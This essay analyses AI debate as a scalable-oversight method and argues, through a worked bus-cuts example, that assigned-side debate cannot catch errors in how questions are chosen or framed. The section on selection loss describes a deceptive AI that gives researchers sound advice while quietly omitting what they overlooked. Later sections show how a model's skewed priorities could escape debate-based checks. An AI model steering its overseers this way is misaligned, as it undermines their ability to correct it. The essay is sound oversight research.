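# Framing and question-selection errors that assigned-side debate between AIs cannot surface

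## How assigned-side debate works and what it takes as given

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems, usually copies of one model, argue over the answer to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Most experiments so far have used assigned-side debate, in which the organiser tells each debater which answer to defend, regardless of which answer it would have given on its own. A correct verdict in such a debate means only that the better of the two answers won. The question may not have been worth asking, and those two answers may not have been the right ones to compare.

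### The problem of checking a stronger system

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People grade or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the graders can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, the same training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

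*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, starts by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person can't perform certain harder tasks but can recognise when they are done well (the paper's example is a simulated robot doing a backflip). For still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI could point the flaw out, but then the person has to judge whether the alleged flaw is real, and the criticism may have flaws of its own. Under the proposal, the AIs keep responding to each other's criticisms until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

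*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that explains debate to researchers outside machine learning, gives "design the best transit system" as an example of a task too large for a person to evaluate. A city official can read a finished plan and still not know whether a better one existed.

### The game of 2018

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
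2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. A typical instruction is to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

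The debaters learn by self-play, as game-playing programs learn chess or Go. Both run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which keeps them evenly matched, and each improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, shows what the reward can look like in practice. A judge model reads an argument for answer A and an argument for answer B and produces a raw score for each answer. The advocate of A receives A's score minus B's, and the advocate of B receives the same number with the sign reversed. (The experiments also added a general quality score, which turned out to be unnecessary.)

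These steps are mainly a training procedure. After training, the model can stop after step two and just answer, since the hope is that the prospect of a debate has already taught it to give answers that would survive one.

That hope rests on Irving and his co-authors' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

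Their prime-counting example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number, and there are far too many for the judge to count. One debater, Alice, states a total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, names that half. Alice then splits it, Bob names the bad quarter, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and check one number, yet a false total could not survive against a competent opponent. Neither the debaters nor the judge have to consider why anyone wanted the count.

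The mathematics has the same shape. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Alice wins the debate on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement (x₂), and so on, after which the judge accepts her case. With a polynomial number of statements and perfect play, such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP, a class that theorists believe is much smaller. Irving and his co-authors present this result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to match it.

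The quantifiers ∃ and ∀ range over the statements but not over q, which has to come from outside. So the theorem guarantees a right answer to whatever question is supplied, even a pointless one. An organiser could make "which question should we be asking?" the question q, but somebody would still have to choose it. Later theory has mostly worked within these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier theoretical research as designing rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments, all of which comes after step one.

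### Who decides what each debater argues

The original game did not assign sides to the debaters. They could choose what to argue for, and both could argue for the same thing, as the 2018 paper explains in a section headed "No one is forced to lie". The paper's reasons were that nobody knows in advance what an adversary rewarded for fooling people would be like, and that developers should avoid training systems explicitly for deception.

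The paper's own experiment nevertheless fixed the sides. Two programs argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a judge, and the experimenters made one honest and the other a liar so that they could test whether honesty wins. For a similar game between people, about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, the paper recommends drawing the sides at random, because human debaters might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth.

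Assigning sides began as an experimental device and became the usual form of debate. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned their human debaters to two possible answers, one of them correct. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, wrote an assigned answer into each debater's prompt, and noted that their form of debate was inspired by the 2018 proposal but works differently. The Anthropic note lists a two-choice question with assigned answers first among the defining features of its agenda. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still described the judge's task as discerning which debater is defending the correct answer, which presumes that the debaters defend different answers.

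Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, named the distinction between assigned-role protocols and open-role ones, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other automatically gets the opposite. They left to future work a third form, in which both debaters choose freely and may agree. This is close to what the 2018 paper described. In the table, the organiser is whoever sets up the debate, which may be an experimenter, a developer or, in some planning tasks, an AI system.

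| Form | Who fixes the question | Who fixes the options | Who fixes the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-answer debate | The organiser | The debaters, by stating their answers | Each debater for itself; both may take the same side |
| Open-role debate | The organiser | The organiser | One debater picks; the other must oppose |
| Assigned-side debate | The organiser | The organiser | The organiser |

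Some recent work has moved back toward free-answer debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one model write its own solution and a second model declare whether it agrees, and both can win. This is closer to free-answer debate than to the open-role form, though the second model comments on an existing answer instead of offering its own. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on training debaters, found no published work that trained language models in a setting where they could choose their position, and set out to fill that gap.

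The organiser fixes the question in every form of assigned-side debate. Khan and colleagues' notation reflects this. They define a debate over a dataset of triples (q, a₁, a₂), each a question with two candidate answers, and the judge returns either a₁ or a₂. They took the questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and kept only those where every annotator with unlimited time had picked the correct answer and rated the question unambiguous. The wrong option was the best distractor. A debate on such material always has a well-posed question and the right answer among the options, because people ensured both beforehand.

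### What assigning sides achieves

A good reason to assign sides is that two copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. If both hold the same false belief and are free to choose their answers, they may agree, and the judge hears no case against that belief. Training should in principle reward a copy for disagreeing, but only once some copy has happened to try it. Assigning sides removes this dependence on luck by requiring one copy to argue against the shared belief.

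The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives much the same rationale: copies of an AI that learn to argue for opposite positions should together raise the best relevant arguments for the judge to weigh. Models do seem able to argue an assigned side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what models believed and then had them argue both ways. The judge found arguments against the models' own beliefs less persuasive, though a second model rated them higher in quality. Fixed sides also let experimenters swap the roles and average the results, which matters because some answers are easier to defend than others.

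Whenever one answer is right and the other wrong, assigning sides makes one debater practise defending the wrong answer, which the 2018 paper aimed to avoid.

The benefit is also limited to the positions that are assigned. One copy must argue for B even if both wrongly believe that A is better, but neither has to object if both wrongly believe that A and B are the options worth comparing.

### Agenda and value error

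The agenda of a debate is everything settled before it starts: the question, any sub-questions, the options, the wording and the criteria. People set the agenda in the experiments above, but the AI system would set much of it in the uses researchers have in mind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. Developers would send the agent a question, and it would work alone for a fixed period, for instance twelve hours in place of one or two weeks of human labour, before returning something like a research paper. The agent would choose a great many smaller questions itself as it worked.

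A value error is a systematic mistake about what matters or how much it matters. A model that miscounts the passengers on a bus route has made a mistake of fact, and an opponent can produce the right count. It makes a value error if it counts them correctly but treats some of them as hardly worth carrying. The two kinds of mistake are hard to separate in practice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes values as entangled with many facts about the world. Many choices that look technical also include a judgment about what matters. For example, the hours that a passenger survey covers determine whose journeys the planners see.

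Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements from the scope of their argument, but they warn in a footnote that debate on questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or "suboptimal framings". They think debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat, though other methods might still be necessary.

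In a hypothetical case, a city has to save money on its buses and asks a model to plan the cuts. The model uses the correct timetables, costs and passenger numbers. Its only fault is that it gives too little weight to people who travel at night, such as hospital cleaners and warehouse staff who have no other way to get home. This fault could enter the plan at several points before any debater makes a statement.

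- The question. The model can ask which route to drop, or whether to drop routes at all when the city could raise fares or run daytime buses a little less often.
- The decomposition, that is, the way the model splits the task into smaller ones for separate judgement. One sub-question might ask which cuts would least affect commuters, with "commuters" meaning people who travel between seven and seven.
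- The options. Two night routes can appear on the shortlist while a busy daytime route with buses to spare does not.
- The wording. "Which route should be cut?" carries a presupposition, something that the question takes to be true and that any direct answer accepts. Here it is that some route should go.
- The criteria. An instruction to the judge to prefer the plan that keeps the most passenger journeys will count against services that run nearly empty, however badly their few passengers need them.

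Suppose the error enters through the question and its options. The model gives too little weight to night journeys, so cutting night services seems to do the least harm, and it generates the question "Should route A or route B be cut?" Both are night routes. Running the main daytime route every twelve minutes instead of every ten would save as much without stranding anyone, but the model dropped that idea early in its planning.

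The organiser assigns one copy of the model to argue for cutting A and another to argue for cutting B. Both argue well and cite real passenger counts, which the judge can check. The advocate of cutting B points out that most of B's passengers live within a short walk of another night service, while A's passengers do not. The advocate of cutting A has no good reply, and the judge decides to cut B. That is the right choice between the two routes, and someone who gave full weight to night travellers' interests would have made it too.

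## Why debaters gain nothing by attacking the question

Neither advocate in the bus debate mentioned the daytime route, and their reward gave them no reason to. A model that debates copies of itself can expect to win half the time whatever the question is, so rewarding wins can't train it to pose better questions. Once a debate has started, neither side gains by calling the question a bad one.

### An even chance on every question

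Suppose one policy plays both sides. (A policy is the trained model regarded as a rule for what to do in each situation.) The question q comes with two answers, and a fair coin decides which copy defends which. Let p(q) be the probability that the advocate of answer 1 wins. A given copy defends answer 1 half the time and then wins with probability p(q). Otherwise it defends answer 2 and wins with probability 1 − p(q). Its overall chance is

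P(win | q) = ½ · p(q) + ½ · (1 − p(q)) = ½

The p(q) terms cancel, so the copy wins half its debates whatever the value of p(q), which might be 0.99 for a question with an obvious answer and 0.5 for a close call. An advantage from speaking last doesn't change this, because p(q) already includes it.

If the same policy also chooses the question before the coin toss, picking q with probability π(q), its expected number of wins per debate is the sum of π(q) · ½ over all questions. That sum is ½ however the policy chooses, because the probabilities add up to one. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards choices with higher expected reward, and here every question has the same expected reward. *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on training models by self-play in synthetic games, states the general principle that if every available action leads to the same return, the expected gradient (the average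 push that training gives the weights) is zero. Each debate still ends in a win or a loss, so single results would push the policy towards or away from particular questions, but this noise averages out.

The same reward does teach a model to argue. If one copy finds a reply that the other can't yet answer, it wins more than half its debates until the other catches up. A better question gives neither copy an advantage, because both debate it. Training on arguments might still change how the model picks questions, since the same weights are used for both, but nothing steers that change towards questions that matter more.

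The derivation assumes that a coin flip assigns the sides and that the copies are equally skilled. A model that knew its side in advance could pick questions on which that side is easy to defend. The copies would be unequal if a developer trained the model against older versions of itself, which Irving and colleagues mention as a possible remedy for unstable training. The newer version would then win more than half the time, and most often on questions where its extra skill helps. Some questions would therefore earn more reward than others, but for reasons that don't matter to a bus passenger.

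### Inside a single debate

Once the question is fixed, the judge has to return one of the two answers, and only the difference between them decides who wins, as in Anthropic's scoring rule. Suppose the advocate of cutting A tells the judge that thinning out the daytime service would be better than cutting either route. If the judge is convinced, the scores of both answers, s_A and s_B, fall by some amount c, and

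(s_A − c) − (s_B − c) = s_A − s_B

The advocate has used a turn and gained nothing, unless the judge's instructions reward such a remark. It may even have weakened its case, since it was supposed to argue that A should go.

A debater who is about to lose might attack the question anyway, calling it meaningless in the hope that a confused judge picks more or less at random. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to want more variance when debates end in a plain win or loss, just as a Go player who is behind might start a large fight. But this tactic is just as attractive when the question is a good one, so a judge who heard it would learn mainly that the speaker expected to lose.

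### Selection loss and answer loss

The harm from a badly chosen question can be separated from the harm from a wrong verdict. Let Q be all the questions the city could have asked and S the ones that it put to debate. Let V*(S) be the value the city obtains if every question in S gets the correct answer and the city acts on it, and let V(S) be the value it obtains with the answers that the debates actually produced. "Value" here means value to the people affected, at the weight they deserve and not the weight the model gives them. Then

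V*(Q) − V(S) = [V*(Q) − V*(S)] + [V*(S) − V(S)]

The left side is the total loss. On the right, V*(Q) − V*(S) is the selection loss, the value lost from debating the wrong questions, and V*(S) − V(S) is the answer loss, the value lost from answering those questions wrongly. The equation holds for any values because it only adds and subtracts V*(S). Debate changes the answers, which appear only in V(S), so the selection loss stays the same however good the debaters and the judge become.

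The numbers in this bus example are invented to illustrate scale. All three plans save the same amount of money, so they differ only in how much they harm passengers. A plan's value is 100 minus that harm. The model gives harm to night travellers one twentieth of its proper weight.

| Plan | Harm | Value | Harm as the model counts it | Value as the model counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut night route A | 60 | 40 | 3 | 97 |
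| Cut night route B | 30 | 70 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| Run the daytime route less often | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |

The model scores cutting B and cutting A as the two best plans, so the shortlist includes them and leaves out the daytime plan. The best answer to "Should route A or route B be cut?" gives the city 70 points, while the best answer to any question would have given it 95, so the selection loss is 25. Calculated from the model's scores, the loss is zero, because cutting B has the highest score.

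Suppose also that a judge would correctly choose to cut B six times in ten without a debate and nine times in ten with one.

| Judge | Expected value | Answer loss | Selection loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, no debate | 58 | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| Right 90% of the time, after debate | 67 | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Always right | 70 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The debate is worth holding because it removes three quarters of the answer loss, but even with a perfect judge, the city still ends up 25 points short.

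Debate can also lower accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports one comparison in which debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On the bus question, where the right answer is worth 30 points more than the wrong one, the rise would gain a little under two points and the fall would lose about as much. Elasky and colleagues likewise ask whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness. These are measurements of answer loss, which debate was designed to reduce.

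The split between selection loss and answer loss becomes awkward when the judge's criteria are wrong. If the city tells the judge to keep as many passenger journeys as possible, the "correct" answer under that rule may be the worse one for passengers. This harm counts as selection loss because the criteria are part of the agenda. A judge who misapplied the rule could then accidentally choose the better answer, which would make the answer loss negative.

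*Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar loss in tasks that have many acceptable solutions. In its example, a deceptive AI gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run first but systematically leaves out things they have overlooked. Each piece of advice would pass inspection, and the harm comes from the choice among acceptable outputs. Buhl and colleagues pointed to this line of work when they conceded that debate might miss suboptimal framings. The post is about an AI that makes such choices on purpose, but selection loss doesn't require intent. The bus model causes it while honestly believing that it drew up a good shortlist.

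### Why swapping sides does not help

Forcing a model to argue against its own view may not expose the values behind that view. The agenda already exists when the organiser assigns sides, so swapping them only reverses which answer each copy defends.

In the bus example, let w be the weight that someone gives to night travellers, with w = 1 the proper weight. Cutting A then does 60w of harm and cutting B does 30w. Cutting A is twice as harmful for any positive w, so a debater can argue either side, and a judge can decide correctly, without w ever coming up. The daytime plan does 5 points of harm, so it is better than cutting B only if 30w is more than 5, which means w must be above one sixth. The model's error in w therefore cancels out of the debated comparison between A and B, but it affects the comparison with the daytime plan, which nobody debated.

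If the shortlist had contained one night route and the daytime plan, the advocate of the daytime plan would have had good reason to mention stranded hospital cleaners, and a judge who cared about them could have corrected the model's error. So assigned-side debate can expose a value error when the error changes the ranking of the two assigned answers. But the same error also helped determine which two answers were assigned.

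Assigning a model a side also does not seem to replace its own view, since Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs. However, their experiments concerned beliefs about the answers and did not examine how models choose questions.

### The question in formal models of debate

In all the mathematical models of debate discussed below, the question comes from outside the debate. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), a human begins by asking a question about the world. The paper lists the question among the designer's choices, along with the permitted answers, the rules of argument and the payoffs. A footnote adds that the designer, the person who selects the question and the judge may be different people. The paper then studies how well debate answers the selected question.

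Its main example is the feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, which the debaters can see and the judge can't. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. "How likely is this claim to be true?" has that form. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. The judge works out f̂, the expected value of f given what they revealed, and the first debater receives

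u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

The second receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so whoever's answer lies closer to the judge's estimate comes out ahead.

If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and optimal play produces the true answer. One more relevant feature can break this guarantee. If a claim is true only when N + 1 features all equal 1, an honest debater would need to reveal every one of them, while a dishonest opponent only has to talk about something else. In the worst case, the debate ends with the largest error the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey also describe a case where the last hidden feature can always reverse the answer, so the judge stays at 50%, and another where a debater stalls by raising plausible problems that take time to explain away. In all of these cases, the debate fails to reach the right answer to the question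 it was given. The paper classifies questions as good or bad for debate by whether debate answers them correctly, not by whether anyone needed to ask them.

In a variant where the features are independent pieces of evidence, each revealed feature moves the judge's belief (measured in log-odds) by a fixed amount, and the amounts add up. Some features favour one answer, some favour the other, and irrelevant ones have no effect. A rational debater therefore uses its strongest favourable evidence first and turns to irrelevant features only when that evidence has run out. For the question "Should route A or route B be cut?", the cost of running the daytime route less often is an irrelevant feature. An optimal debater would not use it to attack the question until its favourable evidence had run out, even though it may be the most important fact in the decision.

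Kovařík and Carey's model also yields the one-half result. They randomise the speaking order and treat both debaters equally, which turns the choice of answers to any question into a symmetric zero-sum game. The value of such a game is always zero, which means an even contest on their scale of −1 to 1. They use the symmetry to make debates easier to solve and draw no conclusion about which questions to ask. In their model the debaters choose their own answers, so the result doesn't depend on assigning sides.

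Recent models keep this starting point. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem that runs for T rounds. In each round, the environment supplies a question, a Proposer predicts yes or no, a Responder tries to refute the prediction, and a verifier gives a verdict. The two debaters' losses always add up to T, whatever the questions are. Success is measured by the number of wrong predictions, and a mistake on a trivial question counts as much as one on a serious question.

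They also consider debaters that cooperate to keep the number of wrong predictions low, and show that cooperation succeeds on some problems where opposed debaters can't learn at all. But because the score covers only the answers, objecting to a bad question wouldn't reduce that number, and cooperating debaters would have no more reason to object than opponents would. This suggests that rivalry between the debaters doesn't explain why they don't object.

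*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a human who tries to name the true state of the world from a fixed list and may choose only among answers that the AI agents have given. If the agents all agree, there is no debate and the human has to accept their answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support, and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Then every agent tells the truth if the number of agents is even, and every agent lies if it is odd. Adding one agent can therefore raise the answer loss from zero to its maximum without changing the list.

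The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* comes closest to rewarding an attack on the set-up. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and her opponent, Bob, wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors in them. Bob can therefore attack the way Alice argues, but not the original claim, which is an input to the protocol. The guarantees concern only whether Alice answers that claim correctly, so a correct answer to a pointless question would pass if her argument tolerates small errors in its sub-claims.

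### When the argument fails

The one-half derivation assumes that the debate reward is the only reward. Some training methods also reward a model separately for the questions it poses. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both invents tasks and solves them, and it earns a "learnability" reward for inventing tasks that should improve it most. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes rewarding a proposer for tasks that are difficult for the current solver. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, for tasks that the solver sometimes but not always gets right.

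A reward like this does give the choice of question a training signal, but the signal doesn't reflect what matters to anyone. These methods train models on problems such as code and formal proofs, where an exercise is useful if it challenges the solver. Applied to the bus plan, a difficulty reward might well favour a comparison between two night routes that are almost equally good to cut. That question is hard, but the city loses little by getting it wrong.

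Letting debaters propose their own answers weakens the argument in a different way. The chance of winning is still one half on every question, but a debater can now reject the shortlist by replying "neither" and suggesting the daytime plan. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* goes much further, arguing that a human judge who cares about consequences will end up rewarding whichever output is best for the world, whatever the question was. For example, when the question is 2 + 2, one debater says 4, and the other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and explains why rewarding that answer would do more good. If the judge agrees, debaters learn to ignore the question.

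The essay expresses high confidence that this happens under optimal play with such a judge, and less confidence that it happens in real training. One reader objected that a judge can use the valuable information and still mark "4" as the correct answer, which seems right unless the judge also cares about what the verdict teaches the debaters. The essay says that restricting debaters to a fixed set of answers mostly removes the problem in practice, but it also notes that sometimes the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding in the question. Assigned-side debate has this restriction, so its debaters keep arguing about the question as posed even when they should challenge it.

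Finally, the organiser could ask a question broad enough to include the agenda, such as "How should the city save this money?" S would then cover every plan, the selection loss would be zero, and leaving out the daytime route would be an ordinary mistake that an opponent could win by exposing. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* argued similarly that advice mentioning an overlooked problem should beat advice that doesn't, provided the judge can recognise the problem. But in an assigned-side debate over two complete plans, the judge would see such advice only if one of the plans included the daytime route.

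## How the choice of questions hides a value error

The question "How should the city save this money?" covers every plan, but it is too broad for a judge to settle in one debate. Somebody has to split it into smaller questions, and a large plan raises more of them than a judge has time to hear. If the model that drafts the plan also chooses which questions to debate, a mistake in its values can keep a whole subject out of the debates.

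### From a mistaken weight to a missing question

Suppose the bus model lists 40 candidate questions about the cuts. Eight concern night travellers, such as whether the hospital's late shift ends after the last bus, and the other 32 concern daytime travel. The judge has time for ten debates. The model scores each question by how much harm passengers could suffer if the city got the answer wrong, and it submits the ten with the highest scores. (All the numbers are hypothetical.)

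If the city drew ten questions at random instead, the chance of missing all eight night questions would be

C(32, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.076

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A random draw therefore leaves out night travellers about 7.6% of the time, and the average draw includes two of their questions. A model that ranks those eight last leaves them out every time.

The error in the weight doesn't have to be extreme. Suppose the daytime questions have from 4 to 35 points of harm at stake, in steps of 1, and the night questions have from 25 to 60, in steps of 5. The model multiplies the night figures by the weight it gives to night travellers, which should be 1.

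| Weight given to night travellers | Scores of the night questions | Night questions among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 to 60 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 to 30 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 10 to 24 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 to 3 | 0 |

The tenth-highest daytime question scores 26, and the highest night question scores 60 multiplied by the weight the model gives night travellers, so any weight below about 0.43 excludes all eight night questions. A model that gives night travellers 40% of their proper weight therefore submits the same ten questions as one that gives them 5%.

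Random selection uses many debates on questions that hardly matter. The ten questions it picks have 241 points at stake on average, compared with 305 for the ten daytime questions and 419 for the ten that a correct ranking would pick. But its omissions vary from one draw to the next. If the city plans a second round of cuts and draws again, the chance of missing night travellers both times is about 0.6%, while the model repeats its omission as long as its weight stays the same. Adding debates also helps the random draw more than it helps the model. With 20 debates, the random draw would miss all eight night questions less than 0.2% of the time, while the model with a weight of 0.05 would not reach its first night question until the 33rd debate.

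None of this affects the accuracy of the debates. If the judge gives the right verdict in 90% of debates, whatever the subject, the city can expect nine correct verdicts out of ten under either method. Accuracy is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of debates, so a question that nobody debated doesn't count toward it. An auditor who rechecked all ten verdicts would learn a lot about the answer loss but nothing about the selection loss. If night questions were harder to judge, leaving them out would even raise the measured accuracy.

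The auditor could spot the omission by reading the full list of 40, if the night questions are on it. A model that gives night travel little weight may never have generated them.

### Who would choose the questions in practice

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a deployment in which such a ranking could arise. An AI company would run two copies of one system. An "oracle" copy would help the developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. It couldn't run any code, and the developers would log and monitor its conversations with them. The other copy, the research agent, would be confined to an offline data centre. People would formally choose every question the agent received, but often from options that the oracle had suggested or ranked.

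Debate would continue throughout deployment. Debaters would argue over the question "is this answer true?" for the oracle's answers, and over whether each of the agent's actions was the right next step. The developers would check the agent's finished paper more thoroughly, with several debates covering whether it contained untrue claims and whether it was informative "relative to the original question". They would use the paper only if it passed all of these debates, but a sound, informative paper about a minor question would pass them.

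The footnote on suboptimal framings is about this finished paper, and Buhl and colleagues don't discuss whether the same problem affects the oracle's priorities. Their main argument covers only the agent. They say the oracle would need a separate argument that deals with risks such as persuasion, misleading advice and researchers relying on it too much. A skewed ranking could count as misleading advice even if every statement in it is true.

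Debating the oracle's answers could catch some omissions. If a developer asked for the ten most important questions, an opponent could object that a more important one was missing. But Buhl and colleagues warn that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend deductively, with an argument whose steps a judge can check. A debater might therefore be right that a neglected question matters but be unable to show it. The sketch also excludes value judgements, which may rule out asking for priorities at all.

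### Whether priorities can be free of value judgements

The sketch's sample questions do look free of them. One is about which rule a system should use to store context while it operates a computer. Another is an instruction to the agent to improve a training method on a given measure. In both cases, somebody has already chosen the purpose of the work.

Ranking projects usually reopens the decision about how much weight to give each group's harm. Suppose a city can afford one of two studies. A study of daytime timetables has a 50% chance of finding a change that spares passengers 10 points of harm, so its expected benefit is 5. A study of night shifts has a 40% chance of sparing night travellers 20 points, so its expected benefit is 8. The night study is better if night travellers get their proper weight, but a planner who gives them less than five eighths of that weight will choose the daytime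 study. Two planners can therefore disagree about which study to fund even if they agree on every probability and cost.

The weights don't matter if one study is better for every group, or if all the candidates serve a single goal that everyone measures in the same way, such as lower fuel bills. Ranking the candidates then only requires forecasting. Buhl and colleagues may have had cases like this in mind, since a company that has settled on one aim can ask which research direction is most likely to achieve it. But safety research rarely has just one aim, and choosing between work on deception and work on privacy requires a view about which harm is worse. A strict reading of the exclusion would therefore rule out much of what the oracle is supposed to help with, while a looser one would let value judgements back in as technical advice.

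*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) returns to the subject a year after the sketch and shares three of its four authors. It argues that AI systems doing alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could mislead their developers without meaning to. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Much of the paper is about combining evidence, but a footnote adds "steering a body of research" to these tasks, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough.

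A ranking can be too narrow even when every item belongs in it. All ten daytime questions in the bus example might be worth debating, and a reviewer who checked them one by one could approve them all.

Training on human approval may not fix this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. If the officials who rate lists of questions all travel by day, a list with nothing about night buses may look complete to them, and training would reward the model for producing similar lists.

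The paper also describes how control over questions might shift. At an early stage, people set the targets and broad directions, though the AI systems already make smaller choices, such as which kinds of bad behaviour to look for when they test another model. Later, the AI systems propose new directions and new measures of success, and people act rather like a funding body that reviews the results of a grant. People in that role can reject weak proposals, but they can't approve a direction that nobody has proposed.

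### How far AI systems choose questions now

Most published experiments still belong to the early stage. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents try to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time in a small language model. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents chose the methods, but people had chosen the benchmarks and the ten kinds of misbehaviour they measured, including deception, jailbreaks and flattery of the user's opinions.

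Experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. This comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Starting a run from a researcher's idea didn't improve the outcome. So the agents seem to need little guidance on how to reduce a failure once somebody has defined it and supplied a score.

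They had no way to work on a failure that lacked a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues point out. Some failures lack one because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. People chose the ten failures in the experiment partly because researchers had already studied them widely, and that choice could leave out something important just as an AI system's ranking could.

The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% taught it to prefer the better of two responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. In two further runs, they accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, and the scores were as good or better. A separate audit found much better behaviour on power seeking but worse behaviour on flattery.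 In an earlier project with similar agents, Anthropic gave each one a slightly different starting point to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas.

That is convergence on methods for a fixed problem, which doesn't show that AI systems would choose a narrow set of problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This is evidence against a drastic narrowing of whole topics. However, the comparison credits a model for anticipating what researchers went on to do, not for raising a subject they ignored. It also doesn't show whether scientists who use AI pursue fewer topics.

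Tests of research judgement often leave out the choice of problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark measures only what happens after the problem is chosen. On its eight tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is strong evidence about the model's ability to design experiments, but not about whether it knows which problems are worth studying.

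In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They preferred the research designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but often found the models' questions substantially less valuable than his.

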